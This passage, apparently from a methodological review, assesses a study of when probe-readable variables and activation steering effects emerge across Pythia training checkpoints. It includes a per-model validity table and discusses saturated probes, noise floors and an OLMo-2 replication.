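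She and colleagues found an onset for steering, but they measured it differently. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, extracted a new direction from pairs of contrasting prompts, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the steered text. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. In Pythia, 68% would be around step 97,000, so only Xun's last checkpoint would come after it.

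### The map and the conclusions it supports

Judging steering requires choosing an effect size to look for. The map uses 0.05 in answer-score units, an arbitrary choice for illustration, and compares it with three times each model's noise floor. Behavioural scores within 0.05 of chance count as unresolved.

| Model | Probe, for dating an onset | Model's own answers | Steering, for an effect of 0.05 |
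|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Out of range at all checkpoints | No verdict; no complete series | Unresolved; fine enough, but needs a positive control |
| 410M | Out of range at all checkpoints | No verdict; no complete series | Unresolved; fine enough, but needs a positive control |
| 1B | Out of range at all checkpoints | Unresolved at steps 2,000 to 8,000, otherwise valid | Unresolved; fine enough, but needs a positive control |
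| 2.8B | Out of range at all checkpoints | Unresolved at steps 1,000 to 4,000, otherwise valid | Unresolved; fine enough, but needs a positive control |
| 6.9B | Out of range at all checkpoints | Unresolved at steps 2,000 and 4,000, otherwise valid | Unresolved; too noisy |
| 12B | Out of range at all checkpoints | Unresolved at steps 1,000 and 2,000, otherwise valid | Unresolved; too noisy |

Xun reports checks of the instruments against gold standards, but the grid doesn't pair each steering result with an edit known to change the answer in that cell. If such an edit worked in the four smaller models, their steering cells would become valid for an effect of 0.05. Their null results would be evidence that a unit push along these directions has no effect that large. The two largest models would stay unresolved unless $s_e$ is the right measure of noise.

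Xun's replication on OLMo-2 doesn't change these verdicts. It covered only two model sizes, and the preregistered rules capped the verdict at "weak" for fewer than three. The effects were in the same direction as in Pythia but smaller. The probes were again saturated from the earliest checkpoint, so it is again hard to date when the variable became readable.

Xun's finding that probes can read the variables by step 1,000 holds at all six sizes, though we don't know how much of this a text-only or untrained baseline could match. The narrower steering result also holds at all six sizes. Pushing by a fixed length along these probe directions, at one site, rarely produced a detectable change. This is enough to support Xun's warning against inferring from a probe's accuracy that its direction will steer the model. The early negative effects are worth retesting on new prompts, with pushes scaled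 to the activations.

The claims about development are much weaker. The saturated probes almost guaranteed the order of "readable" and "causal", and the interval for the lag is too wide to rule out an effect of model size. The claim that models use the variable less and less depends on a ratio that falls as activations grow. To find the missing onset, a natural next test would cover steps 0 to 512 and use a task on which a text-only baseline does poorly.
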